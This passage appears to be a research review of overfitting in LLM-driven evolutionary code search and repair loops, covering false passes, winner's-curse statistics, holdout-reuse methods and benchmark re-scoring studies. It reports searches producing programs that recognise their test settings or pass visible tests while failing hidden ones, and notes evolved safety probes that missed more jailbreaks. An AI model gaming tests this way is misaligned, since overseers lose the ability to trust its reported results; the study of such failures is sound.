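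The design has other weaknesses. The researchers created the placebo after running the real loop on the first set, and relaxed the entry rule for the second set when too few problems qualified. Both models are small, and the results might not carry over to program search. A similar experiment with OpenEvolve could swap the artifacts between candidates, so that each prompt contains realistic failure messages about the wrong program.

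### Where iterative optimisation breaks down

A loop can also fail because of choices people make before it starts. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) varied the starting code, the number of examples in each prompt and the length of the record the model sees from each run. It did not compare different kinds of feedback.

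One experiment optimised an agent harness, the code around a language model that lets it carry out tasks on a computer. The loop used 35 tasks for feedback and 15 to choose the final version, which the researchers then scored on 15 others. One starting harness, divided into four modules, solved 60% of the 15 scoring tasks before optimisation. The researchers optimised it with nine different combinations of settings. Only one combination raised the score, to 67%, which is one extra task, and four lowered it.

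A different starting harness, written as a single file, reached 80% with one combination of settings and 40% to 60% with the others. The 80% version solved only 27% of the tasks from a second benchmark, where the top score was 40%. With 15 tasks and one run per task, chance alone could explain many of these differences. Even so, the scores show that dozens of failure records don't guarantee a better program.

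The structure of the starting code also affected results in data-science competitions, but neither structure was consistently better. Nie and colleagues gave the optimiser either one large function to edit or several smaller ones with the same instructions. For predicting house prices, the best program from the single function beat 76% of the entries on the public leaderboard, compared with 55% for the best program from the smaller functions. For a classification task about a fictional spaceship, the best program from the smaller functions beat 87% of entries, compared with 73% for the single function, although the average accuracies were almost identical.

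More feedback in each prompt did not reliably help either. In eight sets of reasoning questions, the loop revised a prompt and a short piece of code that extracted the answer. Each revision used one, three or five examples, with the right answer included whenever the output was wrong. On held-out questions, one example worked best for three sets, three examples for another three sets, and five examples for the remaining two. In four of eight Atari games, revising programs after long stretches of play worked better than revising them after every move, and in the other four it worked worse.

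Long records also take up space that could hold other examples. Nie and colleagues estimate the size of a prompt as

C ≈ c_code + B(c_task + c_step L)

Here *B* is the number of tasks, *L* is the number of recorded steps from each task, and the *c* terms are the lengths of the program, a task description and one step. Doubling *L* at a fixed prompt size means cutting *B*. In tests of three combinations of *B* and *L* at each of ten prompt sizes, the longest records gave the best held-out score at only two sizes.

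### Conditions that favour feedback

Feedback is most useful when the failure message points to the cause. In the LeetCode study, Zhang and Kothari counted an error as fixed if the next version passed more tests. By that measure, the models fixed 88% of compiler errors in Java and 83% of crashes in Python, but only about 34% of wrong answers and 20% of programs that ran too slowly. Compiler errors may be easier to repair, so the message may not explain the whole difference. But for slow programs, the researchers only asked the model to improve its algorithm, without identifying the slow part. The same request also reduced timeouts in Java when they put it in the original prompt, before any test had run.

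Feedback on a wrong answer can still lead to a general repair. On one problem, the OpenAI model o4-mini had to find the cheapest way to make all the numbers in a list equal by increasing them. Its first program compared too few target values and returned 122 for a list where the answer was 118. After seeing this failure, the model added more targets for lists of at least three numbers. After another failure, it compared five targets for lists of any length, and the program passed every test. The model widened its rule rather than adding a special case for each failed list, like the five-number patch to the median function.

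The tests also need to cover the specification and give the right answers. Semmelrock and colleagues trained on easy, moderate and hard instances, and checked every answer against the full set of rules. The test-generation study shows how a weaker check can mislead. When a single accepted program supplied the expected answers, small mechanical changes to the model's test inputs seemed to catch 11 to 13 percentage points more faulty programs. Liang and colleagues then removed every test on which other accepted programs disagreed, and the gain fell to between −1.5 and 2.2 points. Two reviewers judged that about 94% of a sample of the disputed inputs broke the rules of the problem.

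The evidence that it helps to start from a nearly correct program is weaker. The LLMLOOP results and the machine learning competitions both suggest that feedback can fix programs that need a small repair to run. The o4-mini program also started close to correct, passing 98.3% of the tests. But DeepSeek-R1 passed over 99% on another LeetCode problem and failed all ten attempts because its algorithm was too slow, so a high pass rate doesn't mean the remaining repair is small. CheckMate succeeded from an empty program. Its training sets included easy instances, so early candidates could solve some of them and the score could begin to guide the search.

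Finally, the model has to be able to use the feedback. The two reasoning models in the LeetCode study, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, fixed 52% to 60% of their wrong answers, compared with 24% to 31% for the two models without extended reasoning. In the placebo study, the older Qwen model had trouble replying in the required format, and the evaluator could read only about a quarter of its replies during the feedback rounds, compared with about four-fifths of the newer model's. The rates were almost the same with shuffled feedback, so the difficulty probably came from the longer, more complicated prompt rather than from the content of the test results.

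## Why does repeated selection on the same tests lead to overfitting?

A test score is a fair estimate of how well a program works only if nobody used the tests to write or choose the program. Evolutionary code search breaks this condition in three ways. It keeps programs because they passed, it reports the best of many scores, and it uses earlier results to write new programs.

### Wrong programs that pass

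Suppose a model writes 10,000 candidates for a hard task and 1% of them are correct. The tests accept every correct program, but they also accept 5% of the wrong ones. That makes 100 correct programs and 495 wrong ones that pass, so a program picked at random from those that passed has only a 17% chance of being correct. The general formula is

P(correct | passes) = p / (p + (1 − p) f)

where *p* is the share of candidates that are correct and *f* is the share of wrong candidates that pass. Stricter tests that let through only 0.5% of wrong programs would raise the 17% to 67%.

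| Correct candidates (*p*) | Chance that a passing program is correct, *f* = 5% | Same, *f* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 96% |
| 1% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 17% |

The same tests can therefore be reliable on an easy task but misleading on a hard one, where correct programs are rare. People tend to run long searches on hard tasks. Generating more candidates doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct, because the number of wrong programs that pass grows in proportion to the number of correct ones.

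Adding tests lowers *f*, but it mostly removes programs that fail on many inputs. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a 0.5% chance of passing 50 random tests, while one that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 61% chance.

In an evolutionary search, *f* can also rise over time. If the middle-element program from the median example becomes a parent, the model may make it shorter or faster without fixing its mistake on even-length lists. Its offspring then pass the same tests and return wrong answers for the same lists.

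### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally fast, but their measured times vary randomly, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%. On average, the best measurement will be about 3.2 standard deviations better than the true value, so the winner will seem about 6.5% faster than the others when it is no faster. The expected error grows with the number of candidates, from 1.5 standard deviations for the best of 10 to 2.5 for the best of 100 and 3.9 for the best of 10,000.

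*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paper on choosing between AI systems by their benchmark results, explains that the option with the best measured result has probably benefited from luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Some candidates really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If true speeds vary as much as the measurement error, about half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is luck. If they vary three times as much, about a tenth is luck. Late in a search, many candidates are small variations on one program, so their true speeds differ less and luck accounts for more of the winner's lead.

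Averaging ten timings of each program would cut the standard deviation from 2% to about 0.6%, and the winner's false gain from 6.5% to about 2%. If the evaluator measures each program only once, a program with a lucky score can stay in the archive for the rest of the run and keep out a better one.

A small set of tests produces the same kind of error even when the tests are deterministic, because some programs happen to suit its inputs. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this with GEPA, the optimiser that draws verbal lessons from earlier attempts. On the Banking 77 task, the final program was 12.7 percentage points more accurate on the 64 validation items used to select it than on held-out items. With 256 validation items, the gap was 5.2 points. On a second task, TREC, the gap fell from 4.5 points to zero.

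Quadrupling the number of items should halve this kind of noise, so the Banking 77 result roughly matches the theory. The small validation set exaggerated the gain, but the improvement on held-out items was no smaller with 64 validation items than with 256.

### AlphaEvolve's search for better probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a search at Google DeepMind in which noise affected the results. The search used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. It started from a program that trained an existing design called an attention probe, and tried about 2,500 designs in a single run.

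The evaluator trained each probe and measured its errors on validation data. The score was the largest of several weighted error rates, with a weight of 200 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 4 for missed attacks. A 0.1-percentage-point change in the false-alarm rate could therefore affect the score as much as a 5-point change in the missed-attack rate. Training starts from random numbers, so the same design gives a different probe each time.

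Validation error dropped sharply early in the run. Kramár and colleagues believe this came from "climbing randomness", because some random starts happened to suit the weighted score. The evolved designs also improved less on the test data than the validation curve suggested. In response, the researchers had the evaluator train each design from several random starts, which reduced the variance. To decide how much computing to use for this repeated training, they tried simulating a simplified search in which each program had a random true improvement and a random measurement error.

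Some of the improvement was real. For the final comparison, Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starts and chose the best probe by validation error. The weighted test error was 3.53% for the original attention probe and 2.53% for the final evolved design. When they resampled the results to allow for luck in the random starts, the evolved design did better in more than 96% of the resamples.

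Noise may not explain the whole shortfall, because the test data was deliberately different in kind from the validation data. The search score had included some long prompts, and the evolved probe missed only 5% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, compared with 88% for the original. But the score had included no jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and the share of jailbreaks missed rose from 2.4% to 11.3%.

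### When earlier results shape later programs

False passes and lucky scores would occur even if the model wrote all its candidates before anyone ran a test. In that case, statistics can limit how far any of the scores is likely to be from the truth. Take one program and *m* tests drawn at random from the inputs that matter. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the program's score differs from its true pass rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²m). For *k* programs, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, add up the chances, which gives at most 2ke^(−2ε²m). Setting this equal to a small probability *d* and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − *d*, every program satisfies

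gap ≤ √( ln(2k/d) / (2m) )

With 50 tests and *d* = 0.05, the limit is 0.19 for one program and 0.33 for 1,000. If the best of those 1,000 programs scored 0.95, its true pass rate would be at least 0.62. The limit grows slowly with *k* because *k* appears inside a logarithm. The limit doesn't apply to tests that someone picked by hand, such as the four lists of odd length.

The calculation also doesn't apply once test results influence the programs, because it assumes that someone could have listed all 1,000 programs before drawing the tests. In an evolutionary search, later programs depend on how earlier ones did on the tests. If error messages have revealed all 50 inputs and answers, the next program can be a lookup table that scores 1.0 on the tests but fails on almost all other inputs.

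Scores can reveal a lot even without error messages. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on the public leaderboard of a machine learning competition, where entrants predict hidden yes/no labels and see only their overall score. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that got at least half the labels right, and combines them by majority vote. On average, the kept submissions match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

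With 1,000 random submissions and 4,000 hidden labels, a normal approximation gives the combined entry a score of about 61%. It would be right half the time on new data. For 1,000 entries written in advance, the formula above would have limited the gap between the score and accuracy on new data to about 4 percentage points.

### How quickly the guarantee disappears

The theory of adaptive data analysis, which began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), studies this problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives one approach, which is to count the feedback sequences a search could receive. Once the model's random choices are fixed, each sequence leads to one final program. One could in principle list these programs in advance, so the earlier formula applies, with *k* now equal to the number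 of possible sequences.

That number grows very quickly. If each round reveals whether the program passed each of *m* tests, there are 2^m possible results per round and 2^(mT) possible sequences after *T* rounds. The logarithm of this number is *mT* ln 2, so the limit on the gap is at least

√( mT ln 2 / (2m) ) = √( T ln 2 / 2 )

The limit is 0.59 after one round, 0.83 after two and 1.02 after three. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a limit above 1 guarantees nothing. Adding tests doesn't change the limit, because each one adds evidence about the program but also reveals one more result in every round.

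Less detailed feedback makes the guarantee hold for more rounds. If the search receives only the share of tests passed, there are *m* + 1 possible answers per round. If the feedback is only whether the new program beat the best so far, there are two. The table shows the first round at which the limit exceeds 1, with *d* = 0.05.

| Feedback in each round | 50 tests | 500 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Result of every test | 3 | 3 |
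| Share of tests passed | 25 | 161 |
| Better than the best so far, or not | 139 | 1,438 |

Losing the guarantee does not mean a program has overfitted, because the limit has to cover every possible way of using the feedback, including deliberate memorisation. For example, a model could receive all the test results for a hundred rounds and use them to write a correct median function.

But a better proof could not remove the problem in general. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) analyses a search that keeps one program and replaces it whenever a new one scores higher. He proves that the largest possible false gain grows with the square root of the ratio of feedback bits to tests. The counting argument gives the same rate, so it is not too pessimistic about the worst case. The proof assumes that programs can recognise each test and respond to it differently, as a lookup table does.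 In real searches for faster graphics-processor code, Gallego also found programs that recognised their test settings.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to check results against the same data many times while revealing little about it. Their method, Thresholdout, uses a training set that the analyst can study freely and a holdout set that only the algorithm can read. In code search, both could be sets of tests. For each new program, Thresholdout would work as follows:

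1. It compares the program's pass rates on the two sets.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, such as 0.01 plus a little random noise, it returns the training pass rate. The search already knows this number, so it learns only that the two rates are close.
3. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout pass rate with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

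A program that solves the task in general would usually pass the check without using any of the budget. A lookup table of the training tests would use one unit, and the search would receive only an approximate value for the table's poor holdout pass rate. The holdout tests influence the search a little, so they aren't strictly held out, but the noise and the budget limit how much information the search gets from them.

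The number of programs that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them overfit. But to check 1,000 programs to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the proof requires more than 200,000 holdout examples, even with a budget of one. Thresholdout may work better than its proof guarantees, but the guarantee would be of no use for a suite of 50 tests.

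The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method for competition leaderboards, is simpler. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set step, only if the score beats the previous best by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of 0.05, the published score can rise only about 20 times, however many entries people submit, which limits the number of possible feedback sequences. The worst-case error then grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, it can grow with the square root of that number.

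The Ladder guarantees only that the best published score is close to the true score of the best entry so far. This suits a competition but would suit OpenEvolve less well, because OpenEvolve's grid also compares weaker programs with each other, and the Ladder gives no scores for them.

A stricter version reveals only whether each entry beat the previous best. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) calculate its guarantee for 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples. The final model's measured accuracy is within about 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence. With only 50 validation examples, the same formula gives a margin of 47 points.

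Newer methods apply similar ideas to self-improving AI agents. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), the agent learns only whether each change was accepted, and the statistical test for a new change accounts for every possible sequence of earlier decisions. The guarantee in *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) depends on the number of accepted changes, because rejected changes don't alter the agent.

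### Why overfitting may stay below these limits

People often reuse the same data with little harm. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a competition on predicting photo quality and found little overfitting. They suggest that some people unintentionally behave like the Ladder by using the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry is clearly better than their last one.

Short programs offer another explanation. There are far fewer short programs than long ones, so a short program that passes many random tests is less likely to have done so by luck. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, give a standard formula for this. Suppose a learner goes through all possible programs from shortest to longest and returns the first that fits *m* random examples. If some program of length *L* is correct, then with probability at least 1 − *d*,

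error ≤ ( L ln A + ln(2L²/d) ) / m

where *A* is the number of characters in the alphabet. With the 128 characters of basic English text and 50 examples, the limit exceeds 1 for any program longer than eight characters. The formula is this weak because it treats every string of a given length alike, including meaningless ones.

A language model's output is much less varied. Asked for a median function, it will usually write one of a few ordinary programs. If the model had probability *q* of writing a program before it learned anything about the tests, a similar argument replaces the terms for length and gives

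error ≤ ( ln(1/q) + ln(1/d) ) / m

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of writing a particular median function, and the function passes 50 random tests. With *d* = 0.05, the upper limit on its error rate is 11%. If the model instead writes a lookup table of 50 answers, and had a 10% chance of guessing each one, its probability of writing the whole table is 10⁻⁵⁰ and the limit is far above 1. A passing score is therefore much better evidence of a low error rate when the model was likely to write the program in the first place.

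Singhal and colleagues tested how well this preference for ordinary programs works. They gave a language model 100 labelled examples of an unknown rule, such as whether a number is prime, and asked for up to five programs. They then chose the program with the fewest errors on another 100 examples. GPT-5 with tools reached 100% accuracy on 10,000 new examples in 10 of 13 tasks. These results were much better than the statistical guarantee for choosing among five programs with 100 validation examples, which allows up to 35 percentage points of extra error.

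By contrast, a small neural network trained from scratch on 100,000 examples of one of these tasks fitted all of them but did no better than chance on new ones. A short program could express the rule, but the network had no built-in bias toward finding it.

Singhal and colleagues never showed the validation results to the model, so their experiment covers selection but not repeated feedback. Feedback can make unusual programs more likely. For example, the failure message made the five-number patch to the median function more likely.

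Bertran and colleagues tested this idea in a search that used feedback. AI agents based on Claude Opus repeatedly changed and trained machine learning models on eight datasets, guided by validation scores. Another agent summarised each successful strategy in a short prompt, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from only the prompt and the training data. Prompts of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) were largely enough to reproduce the results. The strategies were therefore simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details of the validation set. Agents that received only one bit of feedback per attempt did at least as well as those that saw full scores.

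The researchers then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, and those gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short prompt. So the same kind of agent could overfit heavily when it had the validation data and was told to maximise its score on it.

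These results may not carry over to code search with small test suites, because the validation sets in the main experiments had at least 5,000 examples, which left much less noise for the agents to exploit. Simplicity also isn't a reliable guide to quality. In the AlphaEvolve probe search, a simple early design had a test error of 2.87%, while the more complicated final design had an error of 2.53%.

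## How often do gains on visible tests fail to carry over to unseen tests?

Few people who run evolutionary searches check the results on tests that the search never used. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, cite their own audit of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking. None of the 27 reported how much its results varied between repeated searches on a sealed test set. In the most direct measurement, which comes from programming contests, between a quarter and a third of the searches ended with a program that did worse on private tests than the starting program.

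### Private re-scoring of contest programs

Pelleriti and colleagues made that measurement with EvoTrace, a dataset from May 2026 that records 121 evolutionary searches and the 10,672 programs they produced. The searches used four systems: OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, which revises its own search strategy as it runs. Each search ran for 100 iterations with one of five language models. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical. The other ten come from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, and require a C++ program that finds good solutions to a problem too hard to solve perfectly. In one, the program must draw a polygon around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible.

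The search scored programs on AtCoder's public test cases, but AtCoder decides the real contest on private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues took every program that held the best public score at some point in a run and scored it on the private cases. The table shows the change in AtCoder rating points from the seed program to the final one. For scale, 260 points would have moved one entry in the mackerel contest from fifth place to second. A dash means there was no result to compare, for example because the seed program could not be scored.

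| Problem | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | GEPA | EvoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ahc008 | +37 | +38 | 0 | 0 |
| ahc011 | – | – | – | −3 |
| ahc015 | 0 | +2,194 | 0 | 0 |
| ahc016 | +2 | +7 | +5 | −1 |
| ahc024 | +1,606 | −1,610 | – | 0 |
| ahc025 | −16 | – | 0 | 0 |
| ahc026 | +1,735 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| ahc027 | −69 | +30 | −489 | −45 |
| ahc039 | 0 | −32 | 0 | 0 |
| ahc046 | −1,995 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenEvolve improved on both the public and private tests in four of its nine scored runs. In three runs, the public score rose but the private rating fell, and in the other two the private rating did not change. The private rating changed by an average of +144 points, but the median change was zero.

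Six of the nine losses in the table are under 70 points, and drops of one or three points are too small to mean much. The large changes are more informative. Three runs gained more than 1,600 points, while three lost between 489 and 1,995. Pelleriti and colleagues don't explain these large changes. A program only slightly too specialized to the visible tests would probably not lose 2,000 points, so the final program for ahc046 may have crashed or run out of time on many private cases.

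In 16 of the 35 results, the private rating stayed the same. A public gain with no private gain is also test overfitting, so counting only the losses could understate the problem. But the rating depends on how a program would have placed in the contest, and a small real improvement might not change its place.

The paper's totals don't match its list of results. The list has 35 entries, but the totals add up to 30 scored runs: eight instead of ten for EvoX, seven instead of eight for GEPA, and six instead of eight for ShinkaEvolve. The two counts agree only for OpenEvolve, which has nine. Pelleriti and colleagues say that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, which is consistent with the list, but the totals give three.

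They also conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the system does. On ahc027, three of the four systems lost rating points. But on ahc024, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. It's hard to know how much of this is chance, because there is only one result for each pairing of system and problem. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about any comparison based on single runs. It tested three search strategies on five optimisation tasks, varying the number of independent starts and iterations. The ranking of the strategies changed with the budget, and on one task the strategy that looked worst with one start was the best with forty.

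### What the score gains consist of

Pelleriti and colleagues also used a language model to sort every edit into one or more of nine types, to see where the improvements came from. Its labels exactly matched a human's for about three-quarters of a sample of 200 edits. The most common type was a change to a numerical constant, such as a step size or a time limit. Edits that introduced a more efficient method or a different algorithm were more likely to raise the score, but were less common.

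Many edits also undid earlier ones. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the program's ancestry. In one OpenEvolve run, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few iterations later, then removed it and restored it again.

To see how much of the final score came from constants alone, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and kept their structure fixed. A language model picked up to eight constants in each program and proposed a range for each. A standard tuning method then used the original search's evaluator to try 24 combinations, the first eight at random and the rest guided by earlier results.

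Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. The researchers compared 15 of these tuned programs with the best score that the whole run eventually reached, and 13 matched or beat it. The largest difference was on the problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The evolutionary run reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while a tuned program from the middle of the same run reached 0.886.

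The mathematical tasks ask for a single object and have no unseen inputs, so this result doesn't measure overfitting. The search had found a workable structure by the middle of the run, and 24 trials could then replace most of the remaining iterations, so a rising score late in a run is weak evidence of a new algorithm. On a contest problem, constants tuned on the public cases might suit only those cases, but the experiment did not test this.

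A search's best score also depends partly on luck in what the model happens to write. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a search had found a new best program and, for each one, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. Nearly all of the new programs ran, but very few were the same as the original, and the median one reached 76% of the original's score.

### ShinkaEvolve's own check on the same problems

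Lange and colleagues, who built ShinkaEvolve, had earlier tested it on the same ten AtCoder problems and saw no significant evidence of overfitting. They started each search from the best program found by ALE-Agent, an earlier AI system for these contests, and ran the search for 50 generations. The program with the highest public score averaged 1,923.5 on the private tests. Choosing whichever of the top five public scorers did best on the private tests raised the average only to 1,927.0.

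The difference of 3.5 points measures the loss from using public scores to choose among the finalists. It doesn't show whether the search improved on its starting program. Suppose the starting program has a private rating of 1,900, and the search ends with five similar programs rated between 1,800 and 1,803. Choosing the wrong finalist would lose at most three points, but all five would be about 100 points worse than the starting program. The finalists can easily share a mistake if they descend from the same parent.

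Pelleriti and colleagues compared the final program with the seed, which captures that kind of loss. In a comparable measurement from Lange and colleagues, the final programs beat ALE-Agent's on the private tests by about 2.3% on average, or roughly 43 points if the percentage refers to the same average rating, so their searches helped overall.

An average gain can include large losses on individual problems. In the EvoTrace results, ShinkaEvolve gained 80 points on average despite losing 1,610 on ahc024. On ahc039, the mackerel problem, Lange and colleagues' search gained 260 rating points, while the ShinkaEvolve run in EvoTrace lost 32. The two studies used different starting programs, models and numbers of iterations. Lange and colleagues note that their programs tended to stay close to ALE-Agent's, which would limit both gains and losses.

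### Searches whose gains carried over

Two of ShinkaEvolve's other experiments had clearer results on new data. In one, Lange and colleagues worked on a mixture-of-experts model, a language model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. They evolved the part of the training objective that encourages the model to spread work evenly among the sub-networks. The search tried only 30 versions, and each was scored by training a model with 556 million parameters. The researchers then used the winning formula to train a model with 2.7 billion parameters on about 14 times as much text. The evolved formula did better than the standard one, from which the search had started, at all three strengths they tried.

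This search had little opportunity to overfit. It tried only thirty candidates, so the winner was less likely to be a product of luck than in a search over thousands, and each score came from training on about two billion tokens. Lange and colleagues caution that the larger model was very similar in design to the small one, so the formula might not help a different kind of model.

The other experiment evolved programs that answer competition maths questions by calling a small language model up to ten times. The search used 30 questions from 2024. The winning program also beat simpler designs on questions from 2023 and 2025, and it still helped with other language models. Gideoni and colleagues ran similar searches and found that accuracy dropped by more than 10% on the 2025 questions. These results are compatible, because a program can lose accuracy on new questions and still beat a simple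 design.

Yang and Shi did many more runs, 1,750 in total, but used a simpler search that kept only the best candidate so far, without islands or a grid. Five of the seven main tasks were to improve a prompt, and two were to improve a Python function. One function converts durations such as "1h 30m" to seconds, and the other converts file sizes such as "4MiB" to bytes. The seed programs had four lines and handled only single-letter units. They converted 42% of the held-out durations and 21% of the held-out file sizes correctly.

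Each code search could test up to 12 programs, including the seed, on 24 visible examples. The researchers ran the 24 held-out examples once, after the search ended. They compared two methods with the same testing budget, one in which the model always edited the best candidate so far and one in which it always edited the seed. Editing the best candidate raised held-out accuracy by 24 percentage points on average across the seven tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, and by 22 points across five tasks with the newer Claude Haiku 5.5.

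Building on programs that passed visible tests can therefore bring large gains on unseen ones, but these tasks were well suited to it. Yang and Shi deliberately wrote the seed without some rules that the model could learn from the failures, and they drew the held-out examples from the same categories as the visible ones. If the visible durations included clock times such as "1:30", the held-out durations did too. The tests could not have revealed a program's failure on a format missing from both sets.

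### Repair loops on real software

Ahmed and colleagues at IBM measured overfitting in a single-program repair loop on 449 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Each task has acceptance tests that the project's developers wrote for the real fix. The benchmark hides these tests from the repair system.

For each task, the tool Agentless wrote a patch, and another tool, e-Otter++, wrote a test based on the bug report. If the patch failed the generated test, a language model used the results to select either the code or the test for revision. This process ran for up to 15 rounds. Ahmed and colleagues then ran the hidden tests on every patch that had passed its generated test.

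| Patches | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the generated test before the loop | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Passed only after the loop | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed hidden tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| Overall share that failed hidden tests | 25.5% | 35.9% |

With Claude, about one in five patches that passed at the first attempt was wrong, compared with nearly two in three of those that passed after refinement. Refinement may not explain the whole difference, because the loop received only the 220 tasks on which the first patch had failed. Those tasks were probably harder, which by itself raises the share of passing patches that are wrong. To separate the effect of refinement from that of task difficulty, the researchers would have needed to compare the refined patches with fresh attempts at the same 220 tasks.

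Eight of Claude's 22 refined patches passed the hidden tests, but the loop's net gain was five tasks out of 220. One of the eight tasks already had a correct patch before refinement, and on two other tasks the loop turned a correct patch into a wrong one.

A patch that fails the hidden tests may still be partly correct. In the earlier Django example, the hidden test checks four values. The refined patch should display three of them correctly, including a list and a nested dictionary, and it fails only on the value that JSON cannot represent. The benchmark still counts the patch as a failure, so the overfitting rate doesn't measure how badly the patches fail.

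### Hidden and real tests in the repair loop

One possible remedy is to hide the test code from the model. Ahmed and colleagues first tried this while still giving the model other debugging information, such as which line was probably at fault. They then gave it only the patch's pass/fail result.

| What the model saw | Claude: refined patches that passed | Failed hidden tests | GPT-4o: refined patches that passed | Failed hidden tests |
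|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and debugging information | 22 | 14 (64%) | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Debugging information only | 18 | 13 (72%) | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Pass or fail only | 14 | 8 (57%) | 16 | 11 (69%) |

With less information, the loop produced fewer wrong patches but also fewer correct ones. Claude's wrong patches fell from 14 to 8 and its correct ones from 8 to 6. GPT-4o's correct patches fell from 9 to 5. The groups are too small to tell whether the rates changed, but the results still show that a model can overfit a test it has never read, because the loop keeps trying until a patch passes.

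Ahmed and colleagues also tried giving the loop the developers' real acceptance tests. The reported overfitting rate fell to 5.8% for Claude and 11.3% for GPT-4o. These figures measure something different from the earlier ones because the acceptance tests were now visible, so a patch counted as overfitted only if it passed them but broke one of the project's older tests, which check existing features. The rate excludes mistakes that neither set of tests covers.

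Ahmed and colleagues report that better tests raised the number of tasks Claude solved only from 229 to 243, a gain of about 3% of the benchmark. For many of the remaining tasks, Claude could not write a patch that passed the real tests even when it could read them.

GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) solve far fewer of these tasks than current models do. A stronger model will probably overfit less often on the same tests, because more of its patches are correct to begin with. The difference between Claude and GPT-4o suggests this, as does earlier work on repeated sampling.

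### Repeated sampling without feedback

Some overfitting occurs even when the model gets no feedback. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the simplest way to use tests, which is to have a model write new programs until one passes. They took the programs that passed the original tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, and ran them on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same problems.

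Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, a passing program was less likely to be correct than a single untested attempt by GPT-4o, so generating more programs could never raise their accuracy to the level of that single attempt.

Extra attempts can make the results worse. The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent of the last. According to Stroebl and colleagues, this happens because a model solves the easy problems within a few tries, so later attempts all go to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

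They then calculated when to stop if a correct program earns one point, a wrong program that passes loses four, and giving up scores zero. For all four models compared, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, the best limit was five attempts or fewer, even if computing was free. With a large enough penalty for wrong programs, the best limit was zero. The results varied between models, however. For Code Llama, the share of wrong programs rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was small.

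The wrong programs contained ordinary bugs. One was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow on large inputs. Most of the difference between weak and strong models came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

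These models received no test results, so they couldn't have tailored their programs to the tests. In an evolutionary search, bugs like these can also pass from parent programs to their offspring.

### Program repair before language models

Researchers had met the same problem in GenProg and similar tools, which repaired programs with random edits. GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked the patches. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no patch gave the right output even on the tests GenProg had used, and errors in the testing scripts had let the patches pass. Each of the other 18 bugs had a patch that did pass the tests, but GenProg had correctly fixed only two of them.

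Two related tools, RSRepair and AE, had similar results. Almost all the passing patches worked by removing something, including 104 of GenProg's 110, which were equivalent to deleting code or making the program return or exit early. Some deleted security checks. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how far that alone could go.

| Tool | Bugs with a patch that passes every test | Bugs with a correct patch |
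|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 27 | 3 |
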